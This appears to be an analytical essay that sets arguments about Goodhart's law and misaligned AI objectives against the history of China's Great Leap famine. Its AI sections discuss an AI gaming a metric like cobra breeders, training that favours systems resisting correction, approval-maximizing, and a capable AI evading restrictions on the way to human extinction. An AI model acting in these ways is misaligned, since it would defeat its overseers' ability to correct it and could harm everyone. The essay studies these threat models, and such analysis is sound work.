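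Extremal Goodhart happens when selection pushes the metric into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. One cause is a model that was good enough for ordinary conditions but too simple for extreme ones. Another is a real change in how the system or the measuring instruments behave. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so the link between measured wind and damage changes in the most damaging storms.

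In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own action breaks the link between the metric and the goal. For example, a teacher who alters test scores raises the metric without teaching anybody anything. Manheim and Garrabrant write that this variant needs no incorrect understanding, but later attribute it to mistaken or missing understanding or a lack of foresight. The two statements are consistent if they describe regulators who want different things. A teacher who wants pupils to learn would alter the scores only if they didn't foresee the effect, but a teacher who wants high scores would do it knowingly.

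In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different aims exploits the regulator's metric. The standard example is the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

| Variant | What breaks the link | What true beliefs do for a regulator who wants the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regressional | High scores include lucky errors | Reduce the errors and the surprise, but some error remains while the metric is inexact |
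| Extremal | Scores reach a range where the old relationship fails | Cure it, if they cover that range |
| Causal | His own action moves the metric and not the goal | Cure it, if he foresees the action's effects |
| Adversarial | Somebody else works on the metric | Help him if he learns what the other agent is doing and can stop it |

Better beliefs help with every variant, which supports the optimist. But the table assumes that the regulator wants the goal. If people are the regulator and a capable AI is the other agent, the AI is in the cobra breeder's position and has the better beliefs. What it learns about the world then helps it raise the metric even when that doesn't serve the goal, and people need to know enough about the AI to notice.

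### What happens to anything the objective omits

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a more definite result about incomplete objectives. They describe the world as a list of attributes, all of which a person values. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps increasing that proxy until it can't increase it further.

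Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise one the proxy includes, and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled.

Their example is a website that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the community's well-being, and welfare is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the site starts with 3 for revenue, 3 for quality, 6 for diversity and 6 for well-being, a total of 18. The best arrangement is 5 for each, a total of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and quality, the robot may pass close to that arrangement, which will please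 the designers. But it will continue until revenue and quality are each about 7.1 and, if the lowest possible value is zero, diversity and well-being are both zero. The total is then about 14, which is worse than at the start.

People don't always lose under the theorem's conditions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that driving the omitted attributes to their minimum "may not even be suboptimal". Suppose a person values two things equally and can always exchange one unit of the first for one unit of the second. A robot that maximizes the first by trading away all of the second leaves that person exactly as well off as before.

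Their second theorem gives the condition for unlimited losses. For any level of welfare, the set of achievable states at or above that level must be compact, meaning roughly that no attribute can grow or shrink forever while welfare stays that high. The one-for-one exchange fails this condition because a huge gain in one attribute can always offset a huge loss in the other. When the condition holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the person's welfare below any given level.

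These theorems assume that the robot's objective never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the person can revise the proxy at regular intervals as the state of the world changes, the robot can produce value, even under pessimistic assumptions about how it behaves between revisions. Impact limits, which restrict how much the robot may change the world, can also help. This supports optimists who rely on error correction, but such correction requires that somebody still has the power to revise the objective.

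### A planner who needs nobody

The theorem doesn't quite fit the steel-only planner. He fed the workers even though his objective left them out, along with the dependents. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that every attribute competes with the others for resources, so lowering one always frees something for the rest. Starving the dependents frees grain and labour for steel, but starving the workers doesn't, because the planner needs them to make the steel.

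We can remove the dependence by giving the planner machines. Each of the country's 100 workplaces can be a field or a furnace, and until now each has had one worker. A machine makes one tonne of grain or steel a year, as a worker does, but needs no food. The planner puts one in every workplace.

A planner who wants to feed everyone first and then make steel assigns 75 machines to the fields and 25 to the furnaces. Everyone eats, and nobody has to work. The planner who wants only steel assigns all 100 to the furnaces. He gets 100 tonnes of steel, twice as much as before, and all 150 people go unfed.

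He can't see the problem in his figures, because he forecast 100 tonnes of steel and got 100. When he depended on workers, a mistake about their rations would have reduced steel output, and he would have corrected it for the sake of the steel. Now that he doesn't depend on them, the entire population can starve without reducing output.

Now suppose he wrongly believes that every machine needs a human operator. He then needs 100 workers again, so he puts 50 machines on the fields to feed them and makes 50 tonnes of steel. Only the 50 dependents go unfed. If an engineer tells him the truth, the number unfed rises to 150.

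| Planner with machines | Belief about operators | Steel | Unfed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone fed, then steel | Not needed (true) | 25 t | 0 |
| Steel only | One per machine (false) | 50 t | 50 |
| Steel only | Not needed (true) | 100 t | 150 |

The pessimist's claim that an accurate model makes a wrong objective more dangerous is therefore too simple. In the four cases without machines, better beliefs about farming reduced the harm under both objectives. Better beliefs increase the harm once the agent can use them to manage without the people it was keeping alive. The danger comes from a wrong objective in an agent capable enough to stop depending on people.

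David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that the planner will find a use for the workers. The law says that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but not that a worker's share will be enough to live on. If the invented country had spare workplaces, the planner would want the workers, because two of them on two spare plots could grow enough for both and make a tonne of steel between them. But the number of workplaces is fixed, and a person who takes one has to eat while a machine doesn't. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* points out that Ricardo's law didn't keep horses out of the glue factories once cars arrived.

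The example is extreme, because the planner wants only steel and controls every field. Nobody plans to give an AI that objective. But the same problem arises for any good thing an objective leaves out, even if it includes a dozen others.

### When optimizing a proxy is harmless

When Shah complained of a lack of arguments, Worley sent him to an earlier post, *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment*. The post gives the example of colonial Hanoi, where a bounty on rat tails led people to cut the tails off live rats and release them to breed. Worley also describes how, for a couple of years as a child, he tried to do everything efficiently, down to how he held his cereal spoon, until he saw that he was losing more than he gained.

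The cereal story supports Shah at least as much as Worley, since the boy noticed and stopped. Worley answers that the boy could correct himself because he knew what he had wanted, and that a state or an AI might have kept going long past the point where the boy noticed the problem. Worley also says he disagrees with other researchers partly about speed. People who expect AI to become superhuman slowly expect many chances to make corrections, and he doesn't.

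His commenters doubted that the curse is so powerful. One pointed out that it applies to buying apples at the grocery store, where it causes no catastrophes. Another thought that, given fairly weak assumptions about the errors, an optimizer would be disappointed but would still do better on average than somebody who didn't optimize. Those assumptions have to rule out cases like Arbital's ten actions, where somebody who took the highest estimate did worse than somebody who chose at random, because the errors were far larger for the bad actions than for the good ones. When the errors are about the same size for every option, the second commenter is usually right.

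In *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong tries to say more exactly when the fear is justified. He considers a robot that can go left or right and doesn't know which side earns a reward. Suppose it thinks left is 60% likely, has 100 turns, and never finds out how it did. If each turn on the correct side is worth one point, spending every turn on the left earns an expected 60 points, while dividing its time equally earns 50. The robot's best strategy therefore looks like fanatical pursuit of the most likely proxy.

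The answer changes if returns diminish. Suppose the value is the square root of the number of turns on the correct side. Going left every time gives a 60% chance of 10, or 6 on average, while splitting the turns equally gives about 7.1 for certain. *When Goodharting Is Optimal* lists diminishing returns among several reasons to expect trouble. Others are that the true objective may be one the AI thinks unlikely, or one that is hard to satisfy. Armstrong concludes that we fear Goodhart's law because we know something about our values that we haven't managed to put into the objective.

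He makes a related point with nails in *All I know is Goodhart*. Suppose a factory is meant to make nails, but the proxy is the number of metal pieces it makes. A powerful optimizer turns out 1,000 pieces, of which 10 are nails. That is awful if you want nails, but if you valued twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails, this output would score 1,990, while 100 perfect nails would score only 100. Nobody has values like that, but the example shows that optimizing a proxy doesn't have to fail against every possible goal. Goodhart's law is a problem for people because they want many different things, and having lots of one rarely makes up for losing another, which seems plainly true of food and steel.

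### Heavy tails and a limit on optimization

Another line of work is about the errors in the proxy instead of the goal. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* treats the proxy score as the true value plus an independent error. If the error is light-tailed (very large errors are extremely rare), you can optimize as hard as you like. If it is heavy-tailed (huge errors are much more common), you shouldn't optimize too hard.

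As a crude example, suppose one plan in a thousand contains a bug that adds an enormous amount to its score. If a planner looks at 100 plans, they will probably include none with the bug, and he will choose roughly the best of the hundred. If he looks at 10,000, they will include about ten with the bug, and he will choose one of those. That plan will be only about as good as the best of ten, even though he searched a hundred times as many plans.

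A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected that the value and the error are unlikely to be independent, because a proxy usually goes wrong in particular kinds of situation. Majka and El-Mhamdi, in *The Strong, weak and benign Goodhart's law*, have since given a version of the result that doesn't assume independence. Their paper follows El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), who distinguished a weak law, under which optimizing the proxy too far becomes useless for the true goal, from a strong law, under which it becomes harmful.

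Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw a policy conclusion from these results in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. In the February 2026 version, they first question the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the belief that a trained model satisfies the objective its developers trained it on. They think this is almost certainly false for every real system, because the model may be unable to represent the ideal solution, the training data are finite, and training stops before it reaches the best answer. The objective is also an imperfect version of what the developers wanted, so there will always be some gap between the intention and the result.

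Whether that gap matters depends on how common extreme errors are. If they are rarer than extreme values of the true goal, optimization stays useful. As they become more common, optimization becomes useless and then harmful. Maier and his co-authors call the harmful outcome a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because human preferences are complex and the gap can grow in any direction that the objective doesn't constrain. Since nobody can find the breaking point in advance, they want a principled limit on optimization, either by stopping training early or by restricting how much a model can represent.

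Pessimists admit that nobody can measure the tail of the gap between the objective and the true goal, because nobody can write down the true goal. That is a good reason to be careful, but equally a reason not to be confident that the tail is heavy. The mathematical results cover particular families of distributions, and applying them to a chatbot's training takes judgement. Any limit on optimization also has to be set at a particular level, and it is hard to leave a safety margin when nobody can locate the point where further optimization does harm.

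The Objective Satisfaction Assumption raises another difficulty. If training never quite produces a system that satisfies its objective, it never quite produces the steel-only planner either. The resulting system might pursue a worse goal than steel, or it might have several weak goals and pursue none of them to the end. Maier and his co-authors expect more training to favour systems that resist correction, because a system that keeps running can keep scoring. The theorems about tails don't establish this additional claim about what kind of agent training produces.

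### Does every flawed goal become fatal?

Pessimists often say that powerful optimization of a slightly wrong goal would kill everyone. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) state a cautious version of this claim in *Extinction Risks from AI*. Their weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law is that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true.

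Readers can easily mistake this for a stronger claim, because the two differ only in the order of "every" and "some". The weaker claim is that for virtually every goal, there is some level of optimization that is fatal. The stronger claim is that there is some level of optimization that is fatal for virtually every goal. Suppose one flawed goal becomes fatal at strength 10, another at 100, another at 1,000, and so on without end. No single level is fatal for all of these goals, even though each has a fatal level. An AI of strength 50, for example, would be deadly with the first goal and safe with the rest.

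So somebody can accept the weak version and still think that AI is safe in practice, because the fatal level may be out of reach or people may improve the goal each time results get worse. Kovarik and his co-authors warn that repeated correction can also go wrong, because a system that people correct by giving approval can end up maximizing approval.

The argument they examine for the weak version resembles the story of the planner's machines. We can't write our values down perfectly, because words like "happiness" and "alive" are hard to define in physical terms. An AI with a flawed goal has a reason to disrupt the surroundings people depend on to live, since almost anything can be a resource. Restrictions will fail against a powerful enough agent, because it can act through people, build other machines, dismantle the restrictions or do something nobody foresaw.

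Not every omission from an AI's objective would lead to extinction. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines a superintelligence that has every human value except a liking for novelty. It would give us the same best day over and over. That would be a terrible waste of the future, but people would still be alive. The page calls the scenario implausible because engineers skilled enough to get everything else right could almost certainly avoid this mistake. Soares and Yudkowsky expect the real objective to be much further from human values, so their fear of extinction rests more on the size of that gap than on the effect of a single omission.

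Kovarik and his co-authors also list what a mathematical model would need before it could test the extinction argument. Human concerns can't be basic ingredients of the model, because the difficulty of defining them is part of the argument. The agent must be able to take apart almost anything, human extinction must be possible, and there must be ways around any restriction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model doesn't qualify, because it treats community well-being as an already defined number. The planner's economy doesn't qualify either, because it reduces people to a head count and gives them no way to resist. A model that met every condition might be too complicated to solve, and testing the argument directly would mean building the dangerous AI. Kovarik and his co-authors conclude that extinction by AI could be a real risk that current scientific methods can't detect.

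## Which decisions in the Great Leap rested on false beliefs

Nobody can test the extinction argument without building the AI it describes, but the Great Leap has already happened, and economists have studied its records for decades. For each of its main decisions, we can ask whether a planner with the same priorities but true beliefs would have made the same choice.

Mao's priorities are hard to pin down because he never had to say how many lives he would sacrifice for a tonne of steel. *China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang, 2001) makes the workable assumption that the planner wants to maximize industrial output over time. He feeds people only because industry uses grain and hungry farmers grow less of it, so he is much like the steel-only planner in the invented economy. The test for each policy is whether even the planner in the paper would drop it if he learned the facts.

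### Seeds, soil and sparrows

Close planting, or sowing crops much more densely, rested on the false theory that plants of the same kind do not compete with each other. The competition stunted their growth and lowered yields, according to *Great Chinese Famine*, an online encyclopedia article. Deep ploughing came from Terentiy Maltsev, a colleague of Lysenko, who thought the most fertile soil lay far down. The campaign called for ploughing 33 to 66 centimetres deep instead of the usual 15 to 20. That can help in some soils, but historians generally think it reduced yields in China. So Lysenko's circle contributed to the Leap, even though China had rehabilitated genetics two years earlier.

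No planner gains from stunted wheat, whatever he wants it for. A few trial plots would probably have shown the problem in a single season. Nobody seems to know how much the two techniques reduced the grain harvest, and An and his co-authors had no separate measure of either when they divided the fall in output among its causes.

In 1955, farmers told Mao that sparrows ate grain, and he put them on a list of four pests with rats, flies and mosquitoes. Zhu Xi, a biologist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warned that Frederick the Great had tried to eradicate Prussia's sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of insects and had to import birds. Sparrows do eat grain, but they feed their young mostly on insects, including some that destroy crops. Mao went ahead with the campaign, and people smashed nests and eggs and banged pots so that the birds could not land and dropped from exhaustion. They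 killed about two billion sparrows in 1958 and 1959.

Frank, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Campaigning for Extinction*, estimate how the sparrow campaign affected harvests. Nobody counted sparrows county by county before the campaign, so they used an ecological model to score how suitable each county was for sparrows. Before 1958 the score had no relation to how much grain a county grew. Afterwards, a county one standard deviation more suitable for sparrows (a typical difference between counties) had a 5.3% larger fall in its rice yield and an 8.7% larger fall in its wheat yield. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground and suffer less from the pests that sparrows eat, did better in the same counties, probably because farmers switched to them. The result held when they controlled for steel production and procurement quotas, which makes it less likely that other Great Leap policies explain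 it.

They attribute 19.6% of the national fall in crop yields and nearly two million deaths to the loss of the sparrows. VoxDev, a site that publishes summaries of development research, puts those deaths at about 6% of the famine's total.

The sparrow campaign had plenty of optimization power in the sense that it could carry out a plan. It met its target almost completely, but the planners were wrong about how killing sparrows would affect the grain harvest. Procurement figures suggest that their belief was sincere. The government raised quotas in the counties that lost the most grain, which Frank et al. interpret as a sign that it expected bigger harvests there.

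In November 1959 Zhang Jinfu, the party secretary of the Academy of Sciences, sent Mao a report on what sparrows eat. Mao had it passed to the Academy's scientists, and in March 1960 he told people to stop killing sparrows and kill bedbugs instead. By then China had hardly any sparrows left. It reportedly imported 250,000 from the Soviet Union, though Frank and his co-authors had trouble confirming this. Rice and wheat yields gradually recovered. For optimists, this is a strong example of a mistake that true beliefs would have prevented, although the correction came too late to save nearly two million people.

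### Furnaces and the workers who left the farms

The backyard furnaces look like the same kind of mistake. People built them of mud and brick and burned wood and coal to melt down scrap metal in them. The government admitted that the iron was poor and could meet only rural needs, but still counted it in the national figures, which show steel output more than tripling between 1957 and 1960.

Knowing that the furnaces would not produce usable steel would have stopped a planner who wanted machines, but not one who mainly wanted to announce that China was catching up with Britain. The optimist's reading therefore fits whoever ordered the furnaces expecting usable steel better than it fits the officials who went on reporting the tonnage.

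The furnaces also took labour away from farming, as did other work. The government recruited 16.4 million rural workers to the cities in 1958, about twice the whole industrial workforce of the year before. In one winter it set more than 100 million peasants to work on irrigation, land reclamation and furnaces. The agricultural labour force shrank by 38 million between 1957 and 1958, and sometimes grain rotted in the fields because there were too few people to harvest it.

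China's leaders thought it was safe to sow less grain because they believed the harvest reports. The country grew 195 million tonnes of grain in 1957. For 1958 the government forecast 525 million and then announced 375 million, but the true figure was probably about 200 million. Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, imagined growing grain on a third of the farmland, planting a third with cash crops and trees, and leaving a third fallow. The country never fully adopted his plan, but it cut the area sown with grain by more than 13% in two years.

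An and his co-authors show how a belief like this moves workers. Suppose each industrial worker uses up *n* tonnes of grain a year, counting both his food and the grain that his factory processes, and the state takes *p* tonnes from each farmer. The planner needs enough farmers to supply the factories and no more, so the share of the workforce on farms is

farm share = *n* ÷ (*p* + *n*)

If *n* is 1 and he can take a quarter of a tonne from each farmer, 80 workers in every 100 must farm. If he believes that the new collectives let him take half a tonne, he needs only 67 and sends 13 more to the factories. But if yields haven't risen, the extra quarter of a tonne he takes from each farmer comes out of their own food, so they are weaker the following year and produce less.

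This is why the damage in their model outlasts the planner's mistake. They simulated a planner who believes collectivization has raised farm productivity by 40% when it has lowered it by 5%. He learns the truth after a year and sends workers back to the land, but the harvest still falls to its lowest point that year, because the farmers have been eating too little. If he takes another year to find out, the collapse is deeper and lasts longer.

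An and his co-authors also simulated a planner who is impatient but expects no leap in productivity. For one year he cares 10% less about the future, while productivity falls by the same 5%. He too moves workers off the farms and takes too much grain, and the harvest again collapses the year after. When they combined the false belief with the impatience, the effect was much stronger than with either alone.

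A collapse in the harvest does not by itself show that the leaders were deluded. An and his co-authors think the rush to industrialize would have looked impossible if the leaders had not expected a leap in farming. That seems right about the scale, since a well-informed planner in a hurry would probably not have moved 38 million workers in a year. But he would have moved some, and there would still have been many more people to feed in the cities. *Comparing the Soviet and Chinese Famines* (2016) gives the growth of China's urban population as 8% in 1957 and 15% in 1959, and points to similar growth in the Soviet Union before its famine of 1932–1933. People who move to a city to make steel need grain grown by others, even if every harvest report is accurate.

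### What reduced the harvest

An and his co-authors used records from 25 provinces to estimate how much each cause contributed to the fall in grain output. Their figures are:

| Cause | Share of the fall in output |
| --- | --- |
| Excessive procurement, which left farmers too weak to work well | 51.7% |
| Labour and land moved out of grain | 28.6% |
| Communal kitchens, which wasted food | 17.5% |
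| Bad weather | 16.2% |
| More fertilizer and machinery | −15.8% |

The official Chinese explanation for the fall in grain output was mainly the weather. An earlier version of *The Great Leap Forward* (Li and Yang, 2005) attributed about 80% of the fall to procurement and the diversion of labour and land. The published version reduced this to 61%, which is still most of the fall, but the change suggests that the exact shares depend a good deal on the method. The 19.6% estimate for the sparrow campaign comes from a different method, so we cannot simply add it to these shares.

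The table gives causes for the lost grain, not for the deaths. Procurement does not destroy grain, but the table lists it as the largest cause of the smaller harvest because farmers who had handed over their food one year could not work properly the next. Even a planner who wanted only steel had a reason to avoid taking so much food from farmers.

### Procurement

China had enough food in 1959 to keep everyone alive. Meng, Qian and Yared (2010), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61*, estimate that the country produced almost three times what its people needed for subsistence, even though output per head had fallen by 15% in a year. In the 2015 version of the study, they estimate that the countryside kept enough grain after procurement for about 2,329 calories per person per day. They put the average need at 804 calories to stay alive and 1,871 for heavy work and healthy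 child growth.

The figure of 804 is very low, and most people would not rely much on it, but the villages' average also exceeded the higher figure. Other estimates of the available food are lower, and An et al. cite one of about 1,500 calories a day for the whole country in 1960. That is well short of what a farmer needs, but tens of millions should not have starved if people had shared the food evenly, so it must have been in the wrong places.

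Meng and her co-authors then found that in the famine years, the provinces that grew more grain per head had higher death rates. They found no such relation in ordinary years, and in most famines the places that grow more food have lower death rates. Because officials had falsified harvest reports, the researchers estimated each province's output from its weather, land and population instead, and the pattern remained. It also appeared in 511 counties when they counted how many people born around the famine were still alive in 1990. Some economic historians doubt this finding and still think the famine was worst in the poorest regions.

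Their explanation is that procurement was progressive and inflexible. It was progressive because the state took a larger share of the expected harvest from more productive regions, and inflexible because the state set the amount in advance, based on past harvests, and could not easily change it afterwards. If every region's harvest falls by the same percentage, the most productive region loses the most tonnes. The state still collects the planned amount, so that region ends up with the largest shortage.

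In the 2010 version's worked example, regions A and B and a city each need 100 tonnes of grain to survive, and the city grows none. In a normal year, A harvests 225 tonnes and B harvests 150. One year in five is bad, and both harvests fall by 20%, to 180 and 120. On average, A grows 216 tonnes and B grows 144, for a total of 360. The government cares equally about everyone, so it plans for each place to have 120 tonnes. Every year it takes 96 tonnes from A and 24 from B and gives it all to the city.

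In a normal year this works well, and A keeps 129 tonnes while B keeps 126. In a bad year the city still has its 120 tonnes, but A keeps only 84 and B keeps 96. Both regions go hungry, and A, which grew more, is hungrier.

If the government learns how bad the harvest is in time to act, and cares equally about its people, it takes 80 tonnes from A and 20 from B. The total harvest of 300 tonnes is exactly enough for everybody, so nobody starves. In this version, the famine happens entirely because the government doesn't know about the bad harvest or can't respond to it.

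But suppose the government insists that the city receive its 120 tonnes whatever happens, because the city makes the steel. That leaves 180 tonnes for two regions that together need 200. If the government knows the harvest, it can leave each region 90 tonnes.

| Bad year, tonnes | A keeps | B keeps | City gets | Rural shortage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed procurement, harvest unknown | 84 | 96 | 120 | 20 |
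| Harvest known, everyone counts equally | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Harvest known, city first | 90 | 90 | 120 | 20 |

If the government puts the city first, the countryside is 20 tonnes short whether or not the government knows the size of the harvest. Better information would let it spread the shortage more evenly, which would probably save some lives, since people die fastest where hunger is worst. To remove the shortage, the government would also have to be willing to cut the city's ration.

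Meng et al. write that in the late 1950s the Chinese state took as much grain as it could while leaving rural workers enough to remain productive. A planner who cared only about steel would follow the same rule and let the workers' dependents starve. The high death rates among China's old people and small children fit that rule, but most famines have the same pattern, so it doesn't show that anybody planned the deaths.

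They calculate that their mechanism explains 32 to 43% of the famine's deaths, a figure they call back-of-the-envelope and that leaves room for other causes. They cite the zeal of provincial leaders as one, which another pair of economists linked to about 16%.

The inflated reports made the inflexible system much worse. Cadres in Guangshan county, Henan, reported a harvest of 239,280 tonnes when the actual harvest was 88,392. They set the levy at 75,500 tonnes, a little under a third of the reported harvest but 85% of the actual one. When they could collect only 62,500 tonnes, they launched a brutal campaign against peasants, whom they accused of hiding the rest.

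We can do a similar calculation for the whole country with figures from An et al. In 1957 the state procured 46 million tonnes of grain from a harvest of 195 million, or 24%, and left the villages 149 million. In 1959 it procured 64 million. By then the government was claiming that the 1958 harvest had been 250 million tonnes. If it expected the same in 1959, it would have thought it was taking 26%, slightly more than in 1957, and leaving the villages 186 million. But the real 1959 harvest was about 170 million, so the state took 38% and left them 106 million.

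This is the best evidence for the optimist on procurement, the decision that mattered most. A government that bore the peasants no ill will and did not favour cities could have ordered that procurement if it believed its own statistics. Whether it still believed them in the autumn of 1959 is a separate question.

### Grain exports

China went on exporting grain while its people starved. Net exports averaged 2.11 million tonnes a year between 1953 and 1957 and rose to 3.95 million in 1959. The 1959 exports were only about 2% of the harvest, so they cannot have been the main cause of the famine. But they would have given about 21 million people the full 1,871 calories a day for a year, at the 3,587 calories per kilogram that Meng et al. use.

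China exported grain to pay for foreign machines. According to *Key Arguments* on Frank Dikötter's website, the country bought heavily abroad in 1958, and when the bills arrived the premier, Zhou Enlai, pressed hard for the means to pay them, with Mao's support. A planner who believed that the grain problem was solved would see no harm in exporting grain. A planner who knew better but put industry first might do the same to get the machines. The decision to export grain is therefore the hardest of the main decisions to blame on ignorance alone.

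The South China Morning Post's *45 million died in Mao's Great Leap Forward* reported that Dikötter also claims Mao insisted on sending food to repay the Soviet Union and other communist countries years before he had to, and gave food to poorer countries as aid. If that is right, it does not fit the idea of a planner who put industry first very well either, because repaying a debt early brings prestige and some independence from Moscow but no steel.

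The state's grain reserves raise the same problem. In 1961 the government ended the famine by sending large amounts of grain to the villages, which used up 30 million tonnes of reserves. That was enough to feed about 158 million people for a year at the higher standard, and much of it must have been in store during the worst winter. A planner who knew about the starvation and cared would have released the grain sooner.

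| Decision | The false belief | Would a well-informed planner who put industry first have made it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close planting, deep ploughing | Denser crops and deeper furrows raise yields | No |
| Killing the sparrows | Fewer sparrows mean more grain | No |
| Backyard furnaces | Villages can make usable steel | No, unless he wanted only the figure |
| Moving labour off farms | Far fewer farmers can grow enough | Yes, but on a smaller scale |
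| Procurement in 1959 | The harvest is much bigger than it was | Yes, but less of it, and still with the cities first |
| Exports and reserves | There is grain to spare | Quite possibly |

The top half of the table supports the optimists' view. In the bottom half, false beliefs made things worse, but correcting them would not have been enough. What the leaders knew matters a great deal for those decisions.

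### Lushan

The Party's leaders knew a fair amount about the Leap's problems by early 1959, when they began to moderate some of its policies. In July they met at Lushan, where the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a private letter in which he praised the Leap's achievements but complained about exaggerated reports, waste in the steel campaign and what he called petty-bourgeois fanaticism. Mao circulated the letter at the conference and treated it as an attack on himself. He removed Peng and his supporters and started a nationwide campaign against "rightists".

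The defence minister had noticed the mistake and reported it to Mao, the one person who could reverse it, but Mao did the opposite. According to *Great Leap Forward*, another online encyclopedia article, local officials then misreported more and collected grain more brutally, even as the harvest was falling. Few officials would have wanted to report a shortage after seeing what happened to the defence minister.

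The timing makes it hard to blame what followed on simple ignorance. On 22 August 1959, within days of the conference ending, the government cut its claim for the 1958 harvest from 375 million tonnes to 250 million, admitting that a third of the announced harvest did not exist. Peng had said more or less the same about the reports. The new figure was still about a quarter too high, and the leaders may have believed it. But they now had good reason to distrust whatever the provinces told them next, and that autumn the state collected more grain than in 1957 or 1958.

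In a 2006 article subtitled *A Study in Wilfulness*, the political scientist Thomas Bernstein contrasts Mao's conduct before and after the Lushan conference. Before it, Mao knew that some peasants were going hungry and tried to restrain the officials who were pushing them hardest. Afterwards, he put defending the Leap ahead of the evidence against it. Bernstein does not claim that Mao set out to starve anyone.

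Wilfulness doesn't fit neatly on either side of the dispute. A wilful ruler may sincerely hold a false belief, but he holds it because he has punished the people who would have corrected it. Telling Mao the truth would not have helped, since he had already received it in a letter and it had angered him. The optimist is right that Mao was misinformed by the end of 1959, but the pessimist is right that he had brought this about himself.

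Mao's handling of the sparrows makes this look worse. He read Zhang's report that November, when the state was collecting grain from villages that could not spare it, and within about four months he had accepted that he was wrong, so he could evidently take in an unwelcome fact. But the report came from scientists who were not criticizing the Leap as a whole, and he lost very little by reversing the policy.

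### The remark about half the people

The most notorious evidence about what Mao knew is a remark he made at a meeting in Shanghai in March 1959, a few months before Lushan. He said that when there is not enough to eat people starve, and that it is "better to let half of the people die" so that the rest can eat their fill.

In *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, on his website, Frank Dikötter presents this remark as showing that Mao knew about the horror in the countryside from many reports and still pushed for more grain. He adds that at the same meeting Mao ordered the Party to procure up to a third of the grain, much more than ever before. O'Neill reads the remark similarly in *A calamity made by man*, a review of two books on the famine, calling it irrefutable proof that Mao knew of mass starvation and condoned it.

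The historian Anthony Garnaut disputed this in a 2013 article, arguing that Mao was talking about industrial projects. The government had started more of them than it could supply, and Mao wanted to cancel about half so that the others could be finished. On this reading, the starving people in Mao's remark are a crude metaphor for construction projects short of steel.

The records give Garnaut some support. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Mao Zedong's Interjections at the March 26, 1959, Meeting in Shanghai* (1959) is the version that Dikötter obtained from an archive in Gansu province. A second version, from Hebei, is titled *The Chairman's Interjections during Comrade Bo Yibo's Report on Industrial Production* (1959). Bo was in charge of the industrial plan, so Mao was interrupting a report on industry, not food. The longer quotation in O'Neill's review also starts with a sentence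 that makes more sense if it is about factories: "To distribute resources evenly will only ruin the Great Leap Forward." Garnaut seems more likely than not to be right about what the remark meant. Making that comparison during a famine reflects badly on Mao, but it isn't an order to let people die.

The order to take up to a third of the grain is a better test of Mao's beliefs, but it doesn't settle much either. In March 1959 the official harvest figure was still 375 million tonnes. Taking a third of that would have left the villages 250 million tonnes, more than they had grown in all of 1957. Mao could therefore have given the order expecting no hunger if he believed the figure, or knowing it would cause hunger if he didn't.

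The decisions of the following winter are stronger evidence for the pessimists than anything Mao said in Shanghai. The government did not begin a systematic response until the summer of 1960, when a large proportion of the victims had already died. But these decisions don't fit well with a planner who wanted only steel. Such a planner would have fed the farmers better once he learned that they were starving, because he needed next year's grain, and the 1960 harvest fell by another 16%. A ruler whose position would suffer if Peng were right had a reason to continue the Leap after Lushan that had little to do with grain or steel.

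## Where the false beliefs came from, and whether a capable AI would share them

If the leaders' pursuit of steel and grain produced their false beliefs, a cleverer planner who pursued the same targets in the same way might well form similar beliefs. The optimist treats the beliefs as a defect separate from that pursuit.

### How a boast became a tax

On 8 June 1958, village officials in Henan claimed a wheat yield of about 15 tonnes a hectare, the same yield Lysenko had promised Stalin ten years earlier. According to *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016), other places beat the record within days, and by late September officials in Qinghai were claiming 64 tonnes. The claimed rice record rose from 24 tonnes a hectare in July to about 450 in September, or 45 kilograms per square metre. People called these claims "sputniks", after the satellite the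 Soviet Union had launched the year before.

Provinces exaggerated their harvests too. Fan and his co-authors compare the 1958 harvests that 22 provinces reported with later, corrected figures, and all 22 reports were too high. Jilin exaggerated by 13% and Sichuan by 100%. Shandong reported 50 million tonnes but grew 12 million.

Officials had recently seen people punished for urging caution. In 1957 Mao invited criticism of the Party, then turned on the critics in the Anti-Rightist Campaign, which branded nearly half a million people as enemies. In early 1958 he attacked Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, who ran economic planning and wanted a slower pace, until both confessed to mistakes. Pan Fusheng, the cautious leader of Henan, lost his post, while Ke Qingshi, a regional leader who strongly backed Mao, rose to the Politburo, the Party's top committee.

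Exaggeration might have done little harm if the state had kept its old procurement rule. From 1955 to 1957 it estimated a normal harvest for each piece of land from past yields, fixed that estimate for three years, and took a set share of it. If a village grew more, it did not have to sell the extra. In 1958 the state began to base procurement on the estimated harvest for the coming year, so officials who forecast an unrealistically large harvest had to hand over a share of the forecast amount.

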